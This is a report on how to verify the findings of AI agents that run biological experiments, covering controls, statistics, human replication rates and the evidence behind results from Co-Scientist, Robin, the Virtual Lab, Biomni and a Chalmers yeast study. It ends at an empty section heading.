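# Verifying the results of AI agents that run biological experiments

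## What do agents that run biology experiments do, and what needs checking?

AI agents that run biological experiments choose and carry out their own steps toward a research goal, using software or laboratory equipment. Most now run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The agents read papers, propose hypotheses, write laboratory protocols, analyse data and draft reports. Some work only in computational biology, analysing existing data or running models. Others direct work in a wet lab, where people or robots handle physical samples and reagents. Some of these send instructions to a cloud laboratory, a robotic facility that outside users control remotely.

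Verifying an agent's report means checking its claims one at a time. A claim here is a single checkable statement: a number, a description of a method, or a conclusion about cause. Biologists had trouble checking claims long before agents arrived, but agents produce many more of them. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argues that candidate discoveries now arrive faster than anyone can verify them.

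### One research cycle

In an invented example, an agent investigates whether compound X slows the growth of a strain of baker's yeast. The agent may have read that X slows the growth of a related fungus and found no paper on yeast. It could already have missed one, because its search may not cover the journal that published it.

The agent turns the question into a hypothesis, a statement that an experiment could contradict. An example is that X, at a stated dose, lowers the strain's growth rate by at least a fifth. A looser hypothesis, such as "X affects growth", would fit nearly any result.

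The agent then designs the experiment, which uses eight small yeast cultures in a plastic plate, four with X and four without. X comes dissolved in a solvent, so the four untreated cultures should get the solvent alone. If the agent gives them water instead, any harm from the solvent will look like an effect of X. The untreated cultures serve as a control, a sample whose correct result the experimenter knows in advance. A second control, yeast plus a drug that reliably stops it growing, shows that the experiment can detect a slowdown.

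A robot or a person then carries out the protocol, which may be ambiguous. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (Ross King, 2026) quotes a yeast protocol that calls for incubation "with shaking overnight", which could mean shaking at 20 or 400 revolutions per minute for anything from 12 to 24 hours. Even when the instruction is precise, a robot told to dispense 100 microlitres may deliver a different volume because of a blockage or calibration drift.

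The raw data come from a plate reader, which shines light through each culture at intervals and records how much gets through. A cloudier culture usually contains more yeast, but contaminating bacteria also make a culture cloudy. Software then fits a curve to each culture's readings, extracts a growth rate and compares the two groups, and one swapped column of labels would reverse the result.

Next, the agent writes its claim that X slows yeast growth by blocking a particular enzyme. The experiment tested whether X slows growth, but not whether it blocks the enzyme. Finally, the agent picks its next experiment, such as testing forty chemical relatives of X, and any earlier error will have influenced the choice of those forty tests.

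### Five questions for a check

These errors are of different kinds, so a check that catches one can miss another. King separates four things that a report tends to conflate: the physical event, the instrument's measurement of it, the processed data, and the claim inferred from them. This gives five questions to ask, one about each of these and a fifth about whether the result holds outside the place that produced it.

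| Question | Evidence that can answer it | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Was the work done? | Weights, images or flow readings from the run, since a command log shows only what the robot received | The cloudy wells may hold bacteria |
| Was it measured correctly? | Controls, calibration, a second instrument | A script may have swapped the labels |
| Was it analysed correctly? | A rerun from the raw data, and other reasonable analyses of the same data | The solvent may have caused the slowdown |
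| Does the conclusion follow? | Experiments whose outcomes differ under rival explanations | The effect may belong to one batch of X |
| Does it hold elsewhere? | New experiments by other people with other equipment and materials | Strains and conditions that nobody has tried |

The first question covers fabrication, where an agent reports a result it never produced. For an agent in computational biology, this means asking whether the code ran on this data, and the second question has to be answered by whoever collected the data years before. Automation makes the fifth question easy to answer badly because, as King points out, a robot can repeat a systematic error with exceptional precision. Ten identical runs on one machine therefore show little more than that the machine is consistent.

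### The statistics and the vocabulary

A hypothesis test measures how surprising the data would be if X had no effect. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

If X does nothing, the labels "treated" and "untreated" are arbitrary, and there are 70 ways to assign four "treated" labels among the eight cultures. Suppose all four treated cultures grew more slowly than all four untreated ones. Only that arrangement and the one with the labels swapped give so large a gap between the groups, so p is 2/70, or about 0.03. Biologists conventionally call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05. When X does nothing, up to one such test in twenty will still give a p below 0.05. That is a false positive, a result that appears to show an effect where there is none.

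People often misread the 0.03 as the probability that X is harmless. The American Statistical Association's *The ASA Statement on p-values* (2016) explains the correct reading. Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists the statement's six principles, including that a p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect.

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real effect. It rises with the size of the effect and the number of samples, and falls with noise. With three cultures in each group, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so even a perfect separation gives a p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. This test could therefore never reach significance, however strongly X acted.

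Everything above depends on counting samples properly. Biological replicates are distinct samples, such as separately grown cultures or different mice, and show how much living things vary. Technical replicates are repeated measurements of one sample and show how much the instrument and procedure vary. *Replicates and repeats* (Bell, 2016) gives an example in which researchers report seven values from only two mice. The sample size is two, and Bell advises giving no p-value.

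The mistake is common. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) surveyed published animal studies in which researchers treated the parents and examined the offspring. Only 22 percent replicated the right unit, 46 percent inflated their sample size, and the rest gave too little information to judge. Vague wording also hides the problem. *Reporting quality of quantitative polymerase chain reaction (qPCR) methods in scientific publications* reviewed papers on qPCR, a method for measuring amounts of DNA, and found that they often reported "triplicates" without clarifying which kind. The reviewers gave up trying to extract the distinction consistently. An agent that learned to write methods sections from such papers may well use the same vague wording.

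Reproduction here means getting the same result again from the same data and code. Replication means running the experiment again and collecting new data, and it is independent if the people, equipment and materials have no tie to the original team. Reproducing the yeast result would expose a bug in the growth-rate script but not a contaminated plate. Some authors use these terms differently. King calls a result "reproducible" when it still holds after a change of laboratory, operator or instrument, which counts as replication here.

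### Why a theorem is easier to check than a yeast culture

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can often verify a result immediately by checking every step of a formal proof against fixed rules. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of discovery through AI, puts the false-positive rate of such a check at zero. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) observes that the checker costs little per use, does not drift, and will not accept an invalid proof however persuasive it is. However, Lean cannot check whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant.

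Software is nearly as easy to check. An agent that writes a sorting program can test it on thousands of lists in moments. Passing those tests does not prove the program correct, but the results are hard to fake.

*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) attributes the contrast between mathematics and biology to axioms, because mathematics is the only field in which people derive theories from premises they fixed beforehand. Biologists have to experiment on organisms, which takes time. Even with yeast, one of the quickest organisms to work with, a growth experiment can take days. Designing a new biological molecule is slower, because someone has to synthesise or express it and then test what it does. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) identifies the delay and expense of those steps as the main obstacle to agents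 that learn from their own experiments. Some hypotheses need studies that last years.

The experiment's result is also only partly informative. Suppose the yeast test has 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-positive rate. A significant result is then 16 times as likely if X works as if it does not (0.80 divided by 0.05), so it multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis by 16. That is useful but far from proof, and it assumes that the experiment went as planned. If there is a one-in-twenty chance of a solvent mistake that mimics the effect whether or not X works, the factor drops to about 8, and no statistic computed from the growth curves would show this.

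Negative results are harder to interpret. If all eight cultures grow alike, X may be harmless, but it may also have decayed in the freezer, the robot may never have delivered it, or the test may have had too little statistical power to detect an effect. King argues that the most informative next step after a failed prediction may therefore be a quality-control experiment rather than another test of the theory.

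Ferreira da Silva and colleagues draw a related distinction between verification, which is checking that a workflow ran correctly, and validation, which is checking that its result matches physical reality. A computer can do much of the verification, but validation requires measurement. They use this need for measurement to explain why the strongest claims of autonomous discovery have come from mathematics and computation. This report uses "verifying" to cover both kinds of check.

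This difference in how results are checked affects research strategy as well as confidence in the results. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in mathematics and program search that generate and score huge numbers of candidates, and have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. A biology agent can generate candidates just as fast, but they then have to wait to be tested in the lab. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up different fields at different rates, depending on how far each can remove its validation bottleneck.

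### From Adam's logic to free text

Ross King's group, then at Aberystwyth University, built a robot called Adam that carried out the whole cycle by itself. King considers it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Adam worked on what the group called orphan enzymes, which yeast was thought to make but whose genes nobody had identified.

*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes the procedure. For each orphan enzyme, Adam looked up the genes that encode it in other organisms and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. It expressed each match in formal logic as the hypothesis that the yeast gene encodes the enzyme. It then used a logical model of yeast metabolism to deduce which nutrients should change the growth of a strain that lacked the gene. It tested the prediction by growing multiple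 replicates of that strain and of normal yeast, each with and without the nutrient. The normal yeast and the cultures without the nutrient were the controls.

*The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) reports 20 hypotheses from the robot scientist Adam about which genes encode 13 enzymes. Growth experiments supported 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence, at p < 0.05. Because growth is indirect evidence, the researchers purified the proteins from three of the genes by hand and measured the reaction directly, and the results supported all three hypotheses. They also found strong published evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses. Adam's incomplete database had listed those enzymes as having no known gene, so the six hypotheses served as an unplanned positive control.

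A p-value can be a poor guide to whether a hypothesis is true, as two of Adam's results show. Its second most accurate result, with a p-value below 0.0001, linked a gene called *BCY1* to the enzyme glutaminase. But *BCY1* is known to help regulate a kinase, a type of protein that switches other proteins on and off, and that could explain the growth pattern equally well. Adam's model of yeast did not include control by kinases. Sparkes and colleagues count the conclusion as wrong, though they allow that the gene might do both jobs. Adam's hypothesis about another gene, *MEU1*, had a p-value of 0.14, which is not significant by the usual standard, but the published evidence supported the hypothesis.

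Adam stood out for its record. It took more than 6.6 million readings, and the group linked them to the hypotheses through a tree of over 10,000 research units, ten levels deep, in a logic language called Datalog. Because Adam's assumptions were in a written model, its makers could say exactly which piece was missing in the *BCY1* case. The tradeoff was a narrow range. People had helped build the metabolic model and had designed the basic format of the experiments, according to the University of Cambridge, and Adam could choose only among growth tests of one type. Its successor, Eve, screened drugs and later retested published cancer claims.

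Language-model agents have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They can work on almost any question that a biologist can put into words, and laboratories have confirmed several of their findings. But their reasoning is free text, unlike Datalog, in which each line has one meaning and a program can work out what follows from it. A paragraph of English can be ambiguous or leave out an important assumption, and it may not match what the agent did.

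Ding and colleagues describe the claims of Adam and its successors as auditable by design, but find much less to audit in recent systems. They examined 24 research systems, most of them in computational AI research rather than biology. Of these, 83 percent had released code, but only 38 percent had released the random seeds or traces (step-by-step logs of what the agent did) needed to reproduce a run.

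King wants to recover the old precision by having language models translate claims into formal statements, which logic software could then check for consistency and trace back to evidence. This would help with contradictions and unsupported steps, but it would not have caught the *BCY1* error, where the logic was sound but a fact about yeast was missing.

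## How often do biology findings made by people hold up?

Few published findings in biology are retested the way Adam's makers retested three of its hypotheses. When companies and research networks have repeated other people's experiments, usually fewer than half of the results have held up. That record is the fair standard for judging agents, and it also affects their work because they draw many of their hypotheses from the same papers.

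### Four attempts to count

In the decade before 2012, scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to confirm published cancer findings before building drug projects on them. They confirmed only six of 53 papers that they considered landmarks, or 11 percent (Begley and Ellis, 2012). Amgen probably lowered the success rate by picking papers for their novelty and by also testing the findings in models (cell lines or animals) that the original authors had not used. But when its scientists could not confirm a finding, they tried to contact the original authors, exchange reagents and repeat the experiments under the authors' direction, occasionally in the authors' own laboratories.

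The German drug company Bayer asked 23 of its laboratory heads about 67 projects, most of them in cancer. Bayer's own results fully agreed with the published ones in only 20 to 25 percent of the projects. According to Begley and Ellis, a finding passed if Bayer validated it well enough for the project to continue, which is partly a business decision. They add that some of the papers may be the same ones Amgen tested.

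Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) note in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* that the companies released very little about their failed attempts, which makes the failures hard to explain. In their own project, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, peer reviewers approved each protocol before laboratory work began. The team planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers. Those 50 experiments covered 158 effects, each a single comparison, such as whether a treatment shrank tumours.

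Where the original paper reported a positive effect, the median effect in the repeat was 85 percent smaller. The team applied five yes-or-no tests to each repeat and counted it as successful if it passed at least three. By that rule, repeats succeeded for 40 percent of the positive effects and 80 percent of the null effects, where the original experiment had found no effect, or 46 percent overall. The success rate depends heavily on the rule. Of the positive effects, 79 percent pointed in the same direction as before, though chance alone would give 50 percent. Only 18 percent of the original effect sizes fell inside the repeat's 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values that the new data leave plausible.

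These three efforts all covered prominent or commercially promising work. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative covered more ordinary work, choosing experiments at random from papers by Brazilian institutions, within limits on cost and materials. Each experiment used one of three common methods: a dye test for living cells, a measurement of gene activity, or a maze test of anxiety in rodents. The initiative assigned each of 60 experiments to three laboratories, which wrote their protocols without seeing the original paper. A committee that did not know the results then judged which repeats were valid, and 45 experiments had at least one valid repeat.

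| Test of success | Cancer project, positive effects | Brazilian initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat is significant in the same direction | 42 of 97 (43%) | 9 of 45 (20%) |
| Repeat's estimate is inside the original's 95% confidence interval | 42 of 97 (43%) | 13 of 45 (29%) |
| The two results are compatible, allowing for noise in both | 56 of 97 (58%) | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| At least half of the repeating laboratories call it a success | not used | 19 of 45 (42%) |

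Imprecise original results pass the tests in the lower two rows of numerical tests more easily, because a result with wide error bars is hard to contradict. The first row can be compared with the rate expected if the original cancer results had been accurate. In that case, about 87 percent of the repeats should have been significant in the same direction, which is twice the actual figure.

The Brazilian rates may be lower because the laboratories had no help from the original authors, or because the papers came from less selective journals. The repeats were also noisier than the originals, which reduced their statistical power. Low power explains little of the gap, though, because the rate in the first row rises only to 26 percent among the 35 experiments with enough power.

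No single percentage can therefore serve as the human baseline. If 40 percent of an agent's positive findings were significant again when the experiments were repeated, the agent would roughly match high-profile cancer biology and do twice as well as the Brazilian sample. But if it had tested only safe hypotheses, the comparison would overstate its reliability.

### Could the repeats be at fault?

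In *The risks of the replication drive*, Bissell (2013) warned that the push to replicate could sink promising work and harm the reputations of careful scientists. The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in a blog post, *Replication backlash* (2013), that he understood the frustration but mostly disagreed. He took the complaint as a good sign because it meant the push for replication had become strong enough to provoke a backlash.

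Bissell's worry has some basis. Errington, Mathur and colleagues explain that a repeat can fail because the original result was a fluke, but also because the effect needs narrower conditions than anyone realised or because the second laboratory made mistakes. In Brazil, 95 percent of the repeats departed from the agreed protocol in some way.

Even so, botched repeats probably do not account for most of the failures. The success rate hardly changed when the Brazilian committee threw out 53 of 143 repeats, although this test is imperfect because some flaws make a repeat more likely to succeed. Repeats of the same experiment also agreed with one another somewhat better than with the original, which suggests that part of the problem lay in the published papers. In the cancer project, success was not consistently linked to whether the original authors had shared materials or given helpful answers.

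A successful repeat can also mislead if both experiments share a design flaw. All these projects mostly looked for false positives. Kane and Kimmelman (2021) note in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* that nobody knows how often cancer researchers drop real effects.

### The argument over the word "crisis"

Cobey, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues (2024) surveyed authors from 400 randomly chosen journals for *Biomedical researchers’ perspectives on the reproducibility of research*. Of the 1,630 who gave usable answers, 72 percent saw a reproducibility crisis in biomedicine, but only 27 percent called it significant. In a 2016 *Nature* survey, which also covered other sciences, 52 percent called it significant. Only 7 percent of the people Cobey's team contacted took part, and people who worry about reproducibility may have been more likely to respond.

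The respondents' experience may be more informative than their opinions. Among those who had tried to repeat another team's study, 82 percent had failed at least once. This figure includes researchers who failed only once in ten attempts, so it does not measure how often attempts fail. Authors seldom hear of such failures. Only 11 percent of respondents recalled hearing from someone who could not reproduce their work.

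In *Is science really facing a reproducibility crisis*, Fanelli (2018) considers the idea of a reproducibility crisis mistaken. Times Higher Education's *Claims that reproducibility crisis ‘overblown’ spark debate* gives some of his evidence. Journals retract more papers than they used to, but the number of retractions per retracting journal has not risen. Researchers who publish often and in high-impact journals are also less likely to have their papers retracted.

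This is decent evidence against the idea that science is getting worse. It has little bearing on how often findings fail, because journals retract few papers and a wrong finding can go unretracted. Fanelli accepts that the problems exist and need tackling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results*, other researchers prefer the phrase "credibility revolution" because it draws attention to the reforms that followed.

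### Why findings fail

Small studies, which have low statistical power, tend to exaggerate the effects they find. Suppose compound X slows yeast growth by 10 percent, but the experiment is so noisy that only a difference of at least 25 percent would be significant. Every significant result will then overstate the effect, and a larger repeat will probably find a smaller one. In the cancer project, the median sample size for the original positive effects was eight. The project repeated effects from 15 animal experiments, and the original papers did not report calculating a sample size in advance for any of them.

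Flexible analysis is another reason findings fail to hold up. A researcher has to decide which outliers to drop, which time point to compare and when to stop collecting data. Trying several combinations and reporting the one that gives p below 0.05 is called p-hacking, and people can do it without meaning to cheat. Blinding, which hides from the analyst which samples received the treatment, removes some of the temptation. Begley and Ellis report that researchers had not routinely used it in the studies Amgen could not confirm. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) warns that agents make p-hacking worse because they can run extra analyses with almost no effort.

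Selective publication has a similar effect even if every analysis is sound. If twenty laboratories test a useless compound and only the one with a significant result publishes, readers see one false finding and none of the nineteen failures. Selection also happens within a single paper. Some investigators told Amgen's scientists that they had presented experiments that fitted their hypothesis but did not reflect the whole data set. Failed replications can also go unpublished. In Cobey's survey, a quarter of the researchers who had tried to replicate others' work did not intend to publish the attempt.

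Missing details make a finding hard to test, though they don't make it false. In *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report that the data needed to calculate effect sizes were publicly available for only 4 of the 193 experiments they hoped to repeat.

Materials can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Researchers may be growing a different cancer from the one they intended because a flask was mislabelled or because a few stray cells from a faster-growing line took over the culture. An antibody may stick to proteins other than its target. Results may then repeat with the same stock but fail elsewhere, which is why Begley and Ellis ask for validated reagents and several well-characterised cell lines. In Cobey's survey, 23 percent of respondents thought variable reagents always or very often contribute to irreproducibility,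 and another 24 percent were unsure.

Nobody knows how common fraud is. *New forms of checks and balances are needed to improve research integrity* reports that the US Office of Research Integrity formally investigated 259 misconduct cases from 1994 to 2003. Over the same period, researchers published about 480,000 papers with funding from the National Institutes of Health. That is about one case for every 1,850 papers, not counting unreported fraud. *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, which covers the retests by Adam's successor Eve, describes fraud as probably rare. About a fifth of Cobey's respondents thought fraud contributes always or very often, and another fifth thought it does not contribute at all.

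### The share of significant results that are true

Even honest laboratories that make no mistakes will publish some false findings, and the proportion depends on what they choose to test. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) derives this proportion from the share of tested hypotheses that are true, the power of the tests and the significance threshold.

If biologists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 1 in 10 is true, with a power of 0.8 and a significance threshold of 0.05, they can expect significant results for 80 of the 100 true hypotheses and, by chance, for 45 of the 900 false ones. So 80 of the 125 significant results, or 64 percent, are true.

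Ioannidis writes the power as 1 − β, the threshold as α, and the ratio of true to false hypotheses as R. The share of significant results that are true is then:

(1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

R is the ratio of true hypotheses to false ones, so "1 in 10" means R = 1/9. *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) recommends the simpler odds method used above for the yeast test, which here multiplies R by 16. If 1 hypothesis in 10 is true, the odds become 16 to 9, or the same 64 percent. If 1 in 100 is true, they become 16 to 99, or about 14 percent.

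Ioannidis also adds a term for bias, the fraction of otherwise negative results that flexible analysis or selective reporting makes positive. The table uses his formulas with a significance threshold of 0.05.

| Tested hypotheses that are true | Power 0.8 | Power 0.2 | Power 0.8 and 10% bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 80% | 85% |
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 31% | 39% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 4% | 5% |
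| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply also called *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agree with Ioannidis that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but consider his proof that most findings are false partly circular. His model treats a result with p = 0.001 as no stronger evidence than one that barely passes 0.05, and its bias term weakens all evidence further. As a result, a finding can end up more likely true than false only if the hypothesis had at least even odds of being true before the study.

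Ioannidis replied in a third article called *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2007) that his equations work with any threshold. He added that, even without bias, most findings from outside large randomised studies would probably still have less than a 50 percent chance of being true. The model also treats hypotheses as either true or false, although real effects come in all sizes. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that critics find the model's assumptions pessimistic. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has measured the inputs for biology as a whole, so the formula cannot be used to work out what share of the literature is false.

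### Testing many long shots cheaply

A laboratory that can run only ten experiments will test its ten best ideas, but an agent that can run 10,000 analyses will also test many weaker ones. Perhaps only 1 in 100 of the ideas it tests will be true. At the same power and threshold, it will then get 80 true positives and 495 false ones. That is far more real effects than the laboratory could find, but only about one in seven of the agent's 575 positive results is real.

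Ioannidis gives a more extreme hypothetical case, in which researchers search 100,000 gene variants and ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60 percent power, a variant that just passes the 0.05 threshold has about a 0.12 percent chance of being one of the ten. Real genetics studies had the same problem. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of 600 reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links that researchers had studied at least three times, only six had replicated consistently.

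Moonesinghe and colleagues show that replication raises the share of findings that are true. If someone retests the agent's 575 hits with new data, again at a power of 0.8, about 64 true ones and 25 false ones will pass, so 72 percent of those that pass are true. A second retest raises that to 98 percent, but by then the tests have missed 49 of the original 100 true effects. If only 1 idea in 1,000 is true, only 20 percent of the hits that pass one retest are true.

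In a wet lab, those 575 retests could cost far more than the 10,000 analyses that produced the hits. The calculation also assumes that errors in different rounds are independent, so it fails if the retests repeat a mistake from the first round, such as a missing solvent control.

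## What have agents discovered in biology, and who has confirmed it?

Several biology agents have produced hypotheses that passed a first test in a wet lab. By early December 2026, no independent replication of any of the best-known results had turned up. The agents' developers, or laboratories working with them, have run nearly all the tests so far. The results may still be right, but some have been checked much more thoroughly than others.

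A scale of five levels helps to compare them. A finding can be:

- plausible to experts, meaning that specialists have read the hypothesis and think it worth testing
- active in one assay, an assay being a laboratory test that measures one particular effect
- confirmed by a second method that does not share the weaknesses of the first
- confirmed by an unconnected laboratory
- shown in animals or patients

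The order is not strict, since a company may dose mice before any outsider repeats the original experiment. A pattern that an agent such as Kosmos or OpenScientist finds in existing data ranks only as plausible on this scale until someone runs a new experiment. Adam's makers checked three of its hypotheses with a second method, a stage that most of the newer findings have not reached.

### Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs and liver targets

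Google DeepMind (2026) describes Co-Scientist as a group of agents that generate, debate and refine hypotheses. Scientists steer it as it works. In its best-known test, researchers asked which approved drugs might also treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive cancer of the white blood cells.

Co-Scientist wrote up its ideas in the style of grant proposals, and cancer specialists reviewed them and chose which to test, according to Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026). *Eye on AI*, an overview from the American Association for Cancer Research, gives the number of reviewers as 30. Three of the five drugs tested were active against leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

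Five drugs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, and the 95 percent confidence interval for three successes out of five runs from about 15 to 95 percent. The significance of the result also depends on how often any approved drug would pass the same test. Five approved drugs picked at random would give three or more successes about 6 percent of the time if one in five approved drugs would pass, and half the time if half would.

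Co-Scientist also proposed three new drug targets for liver fibrosis, the scarring that chronic liver disease causes. The targets are among the proteins that control which genes a cell uses, and Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that act on them. Stanford scientists tested these proposals in organoids, small clumps of lab-grown human liver tissue, and saw less scarring and some regrowth of liver cells. They published the work separately in December 2025.

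The Stanford team tested the hypothesis outside Google, using organoids, which resemble a liver more closely than a dish of identical cells does. But Gary Peltz, who led the work, also co-wrote Google's original Co-Scientist paper. His team's experiments were also the first test of the hypothesis, so they were not an independent replication.

### Robin's eye drug

Robin, built by the San Francisco nonprofit FutureHouse, took on more of the research cycle. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. Robin drew on 151 papers to propose ten possible mechanisms, then chose one. A layer of cells behind the retina normally swallows worn-out debris from the light-sensing cells, and a drug that made it swallow more might help. After reviewing about 400 more papers, Robin proposed 30 existing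 drugs, which a language model ranked by comparing them in pairs.

People then ran the experiments on ARPE-19, a standard line of human retinal cells. Robin had suggested using fragments of light-sensing cells as the debris, but the researchers used beads because those were available. The beads glow once a cell has swallowed them and moved them into its acidic digestive compartment. The main control was cells that received only the solvent, which is the control the agent left out in the yeast example. The researchers also ran cells without beads and beads without cells.

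In the first round, a drug called Y-27632 increased swallowing. It blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton. Robin used the results to propose more candidates, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which Japan has approved for glaucoma.

Robin's analysis agent, Finch, calculated that ripasudil increased swallowing in these cells 7.5-fold over the solvent control, while a human scientist calculated a 1.75-fold increase from the same data. The scientist also subtracted background glow, but Ghareeb and colleagues describe that correction as minimal, so it can hardly explain a fourfold gap, and they give no other reason in their main text. Both analyses support the claim that ripasudil increases swallowing in these cells, but the size of the increase is unsettled.

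The comparison between the two drugs is even weaker. The researchers used the highest dose they found in the literature for each drug, which was 100 micromolar for ripasudil and 20 micromolar for Y-27632. Ripasudil may have outperformed Y-27632 only because the cells got five times as much of it. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure.

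Even the number of drugs tested is unclear. Ghareeb and colleagues report five candidates in the first round, but Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) report ten in FutureHouse's own account, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*. The list of doses in Ghareeb and colleagues' paper contains 21 compounds, two of which were given as a pair. That makes 20 treatments, which fits two rounds of ten better than a round of five and a round of ten. The number matters for judging Robin's choices, because one notable drug out of five is twice the success rate of one out of ten.

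At Robin's suggestion, the team also sequenced RNA from cells treated with Y-27632 to see which genes the drug had affected. Finch found that activity of *ABCA1*, a gene involved in pumping fats out of cells, had tripled. This suggests a possible mechanism, but it doesn't confirm the ripasudil result a second time because the cells received a different drug.

By the time *Nature* published the work in May 2026, the team had added experiments in primary human retinal cells, which come more directly from a donor than a long-cultured line such as ARPE-19 does. These experiments make it less likely that the effect is specific to ARPE-19, but they do not show that treatment preserves anyone's sight. Rodriques and colleagues also report Robin's new suggestion that an experimental drug, KL001, could increase swallowing by altering the cells' daily clock. Nature Asia notes that the treatments from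 both Robin and Co-Scientist still need preclinical and clinical tests.

### Proteins designed to bind

The Virtual Lab, a team of language-model agents from Stanford, designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) to bind the spike protein of SARS-CoV-2. *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agents held meetings under an AI "principal investigator" while a human researcher gave high-level direction. The agents chose to modify four known nanobodies and combined existing protein-modelling programs to pick the mutations. Human collaborators made 92 of the designs and measured how well they bound to the spike protein. Two bound to newer variants better than the nanobodies they came from.

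The four parent nanobodies are a good control because comparing the designs with them shows whether the mutations helped. But with 92 designs and the usual 0.05 threshold for "better", four or five would appear to be improvements by chance even if none of the mutations did anything. Two hits are therefore convincing only if their binding is well above the noise and stays there in a fresh batch of protein. Binding also doesn't show that a nanobody protects against infection, since it can bind to the spike without stopping the virus from entering a cell.

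In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins through reasoning and code. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11 percent of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the results are not due to GPT-6 alone.

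The 11 percent result may be stronger evidence of skill than Co-Scientist's 60 percent, because a protein picked at random will hardly ever bind a given target, whereas many approved drugs might slow leukaemia cells at a high enough dose. The Virtual Lab's 2 percent comes from a different kind of task, in which the agents started with proteins that already bound the spike and had to improve on them.

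### Biomni's cloning protocol

Biomni, another Stanford agent, can use a large set of biological databases and software tools. *Science* published the work in July 2026, and Moran covered it in the trade publication BioWorld under the headline *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research 'at expert level' in less time*. The wet-lab evidence is much narrower. Biomni wrote one protocol for cloning, the routine procedure of inserting a chosen piece of DNA into a carrier so that cells will copy it. A person followed the protocol once, and it worked.

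This cloning test measured a skill and produced no discovery, so it doesn't belong on the scale. Cloning does give a clear answer, because a scientist can sequence the DNA to see whether the right piece is in the right place. But one run can't give a failure rate, since a protocol that works only half the time would still have an even chance of passing. AACR also lists limits that Biomni's makers acknowledge, including that it may give foundational papers too little weight and has limited capacity for "deep biological thinking".

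### Nine yeast hypotheses, with the failures included

The yeast study from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden is less famous than the *Nature* papers but easier to judge, because it reports what happened to every hypothesis it lists. In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) combined language models with the formal logic of the Adam era. They used an updated version of senior author Ross King's robot Eve.

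A logic program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns, and a statistical model linked the patterns to amino acid levels inside cells. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, none of which came from the language model. A typical one was that yeast with less arginine would resist caffeine better. For each amino acid under study, the system took the hypothesis with the most weight and chose a negative control, usually a different nutrient that should not have the same effect. Language-model agents then designed the experiment and turned it into instructions for the robots. People prepared stock solutions, moved some plates and files by hand, and reviewed the proposed experiments for safety.

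Of the nine hypotheses, three correctly predicted how the nutrient would change the yeast's resistance, and all three passed the negative control. Three others predicted the opposite of the observed effect, and the last three were inconclusive. One row of the published table seems inconsistent about what the system had predicted. Under the other reading, four predictions would be correct, but the fourth experiment failed its negative control.

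In the six experiments with a clear effect, the system predicted the direction correctly three or four times, about what chance would give. Six experiments are too few to show that its predictions are worthless. The effects may also be real and new even where the prediction was wrong, as happens fairly often in human laboratories.

The arginine result is the best supported. In yeast treated with caffeine, each additional millimolar of arginine reduced growth by 19 percent beyond the separate effects of the two substances. A mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass, confirmed that arginine had built up inside the cells as expected. Alanine, the negative control, was meant to be inert but also reduced growth significantly, though less than arginine did, so the table's "yes" for the negative control needs qualifying.

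In another of the three successes, the compound aminoadipate helped yeast survive formic acid, as predicted. But the amount of aminoadipate inside the cells fell when it should have risen, so the proposed explanation is doubtful, even though the effect may be real.

### How far each result has got

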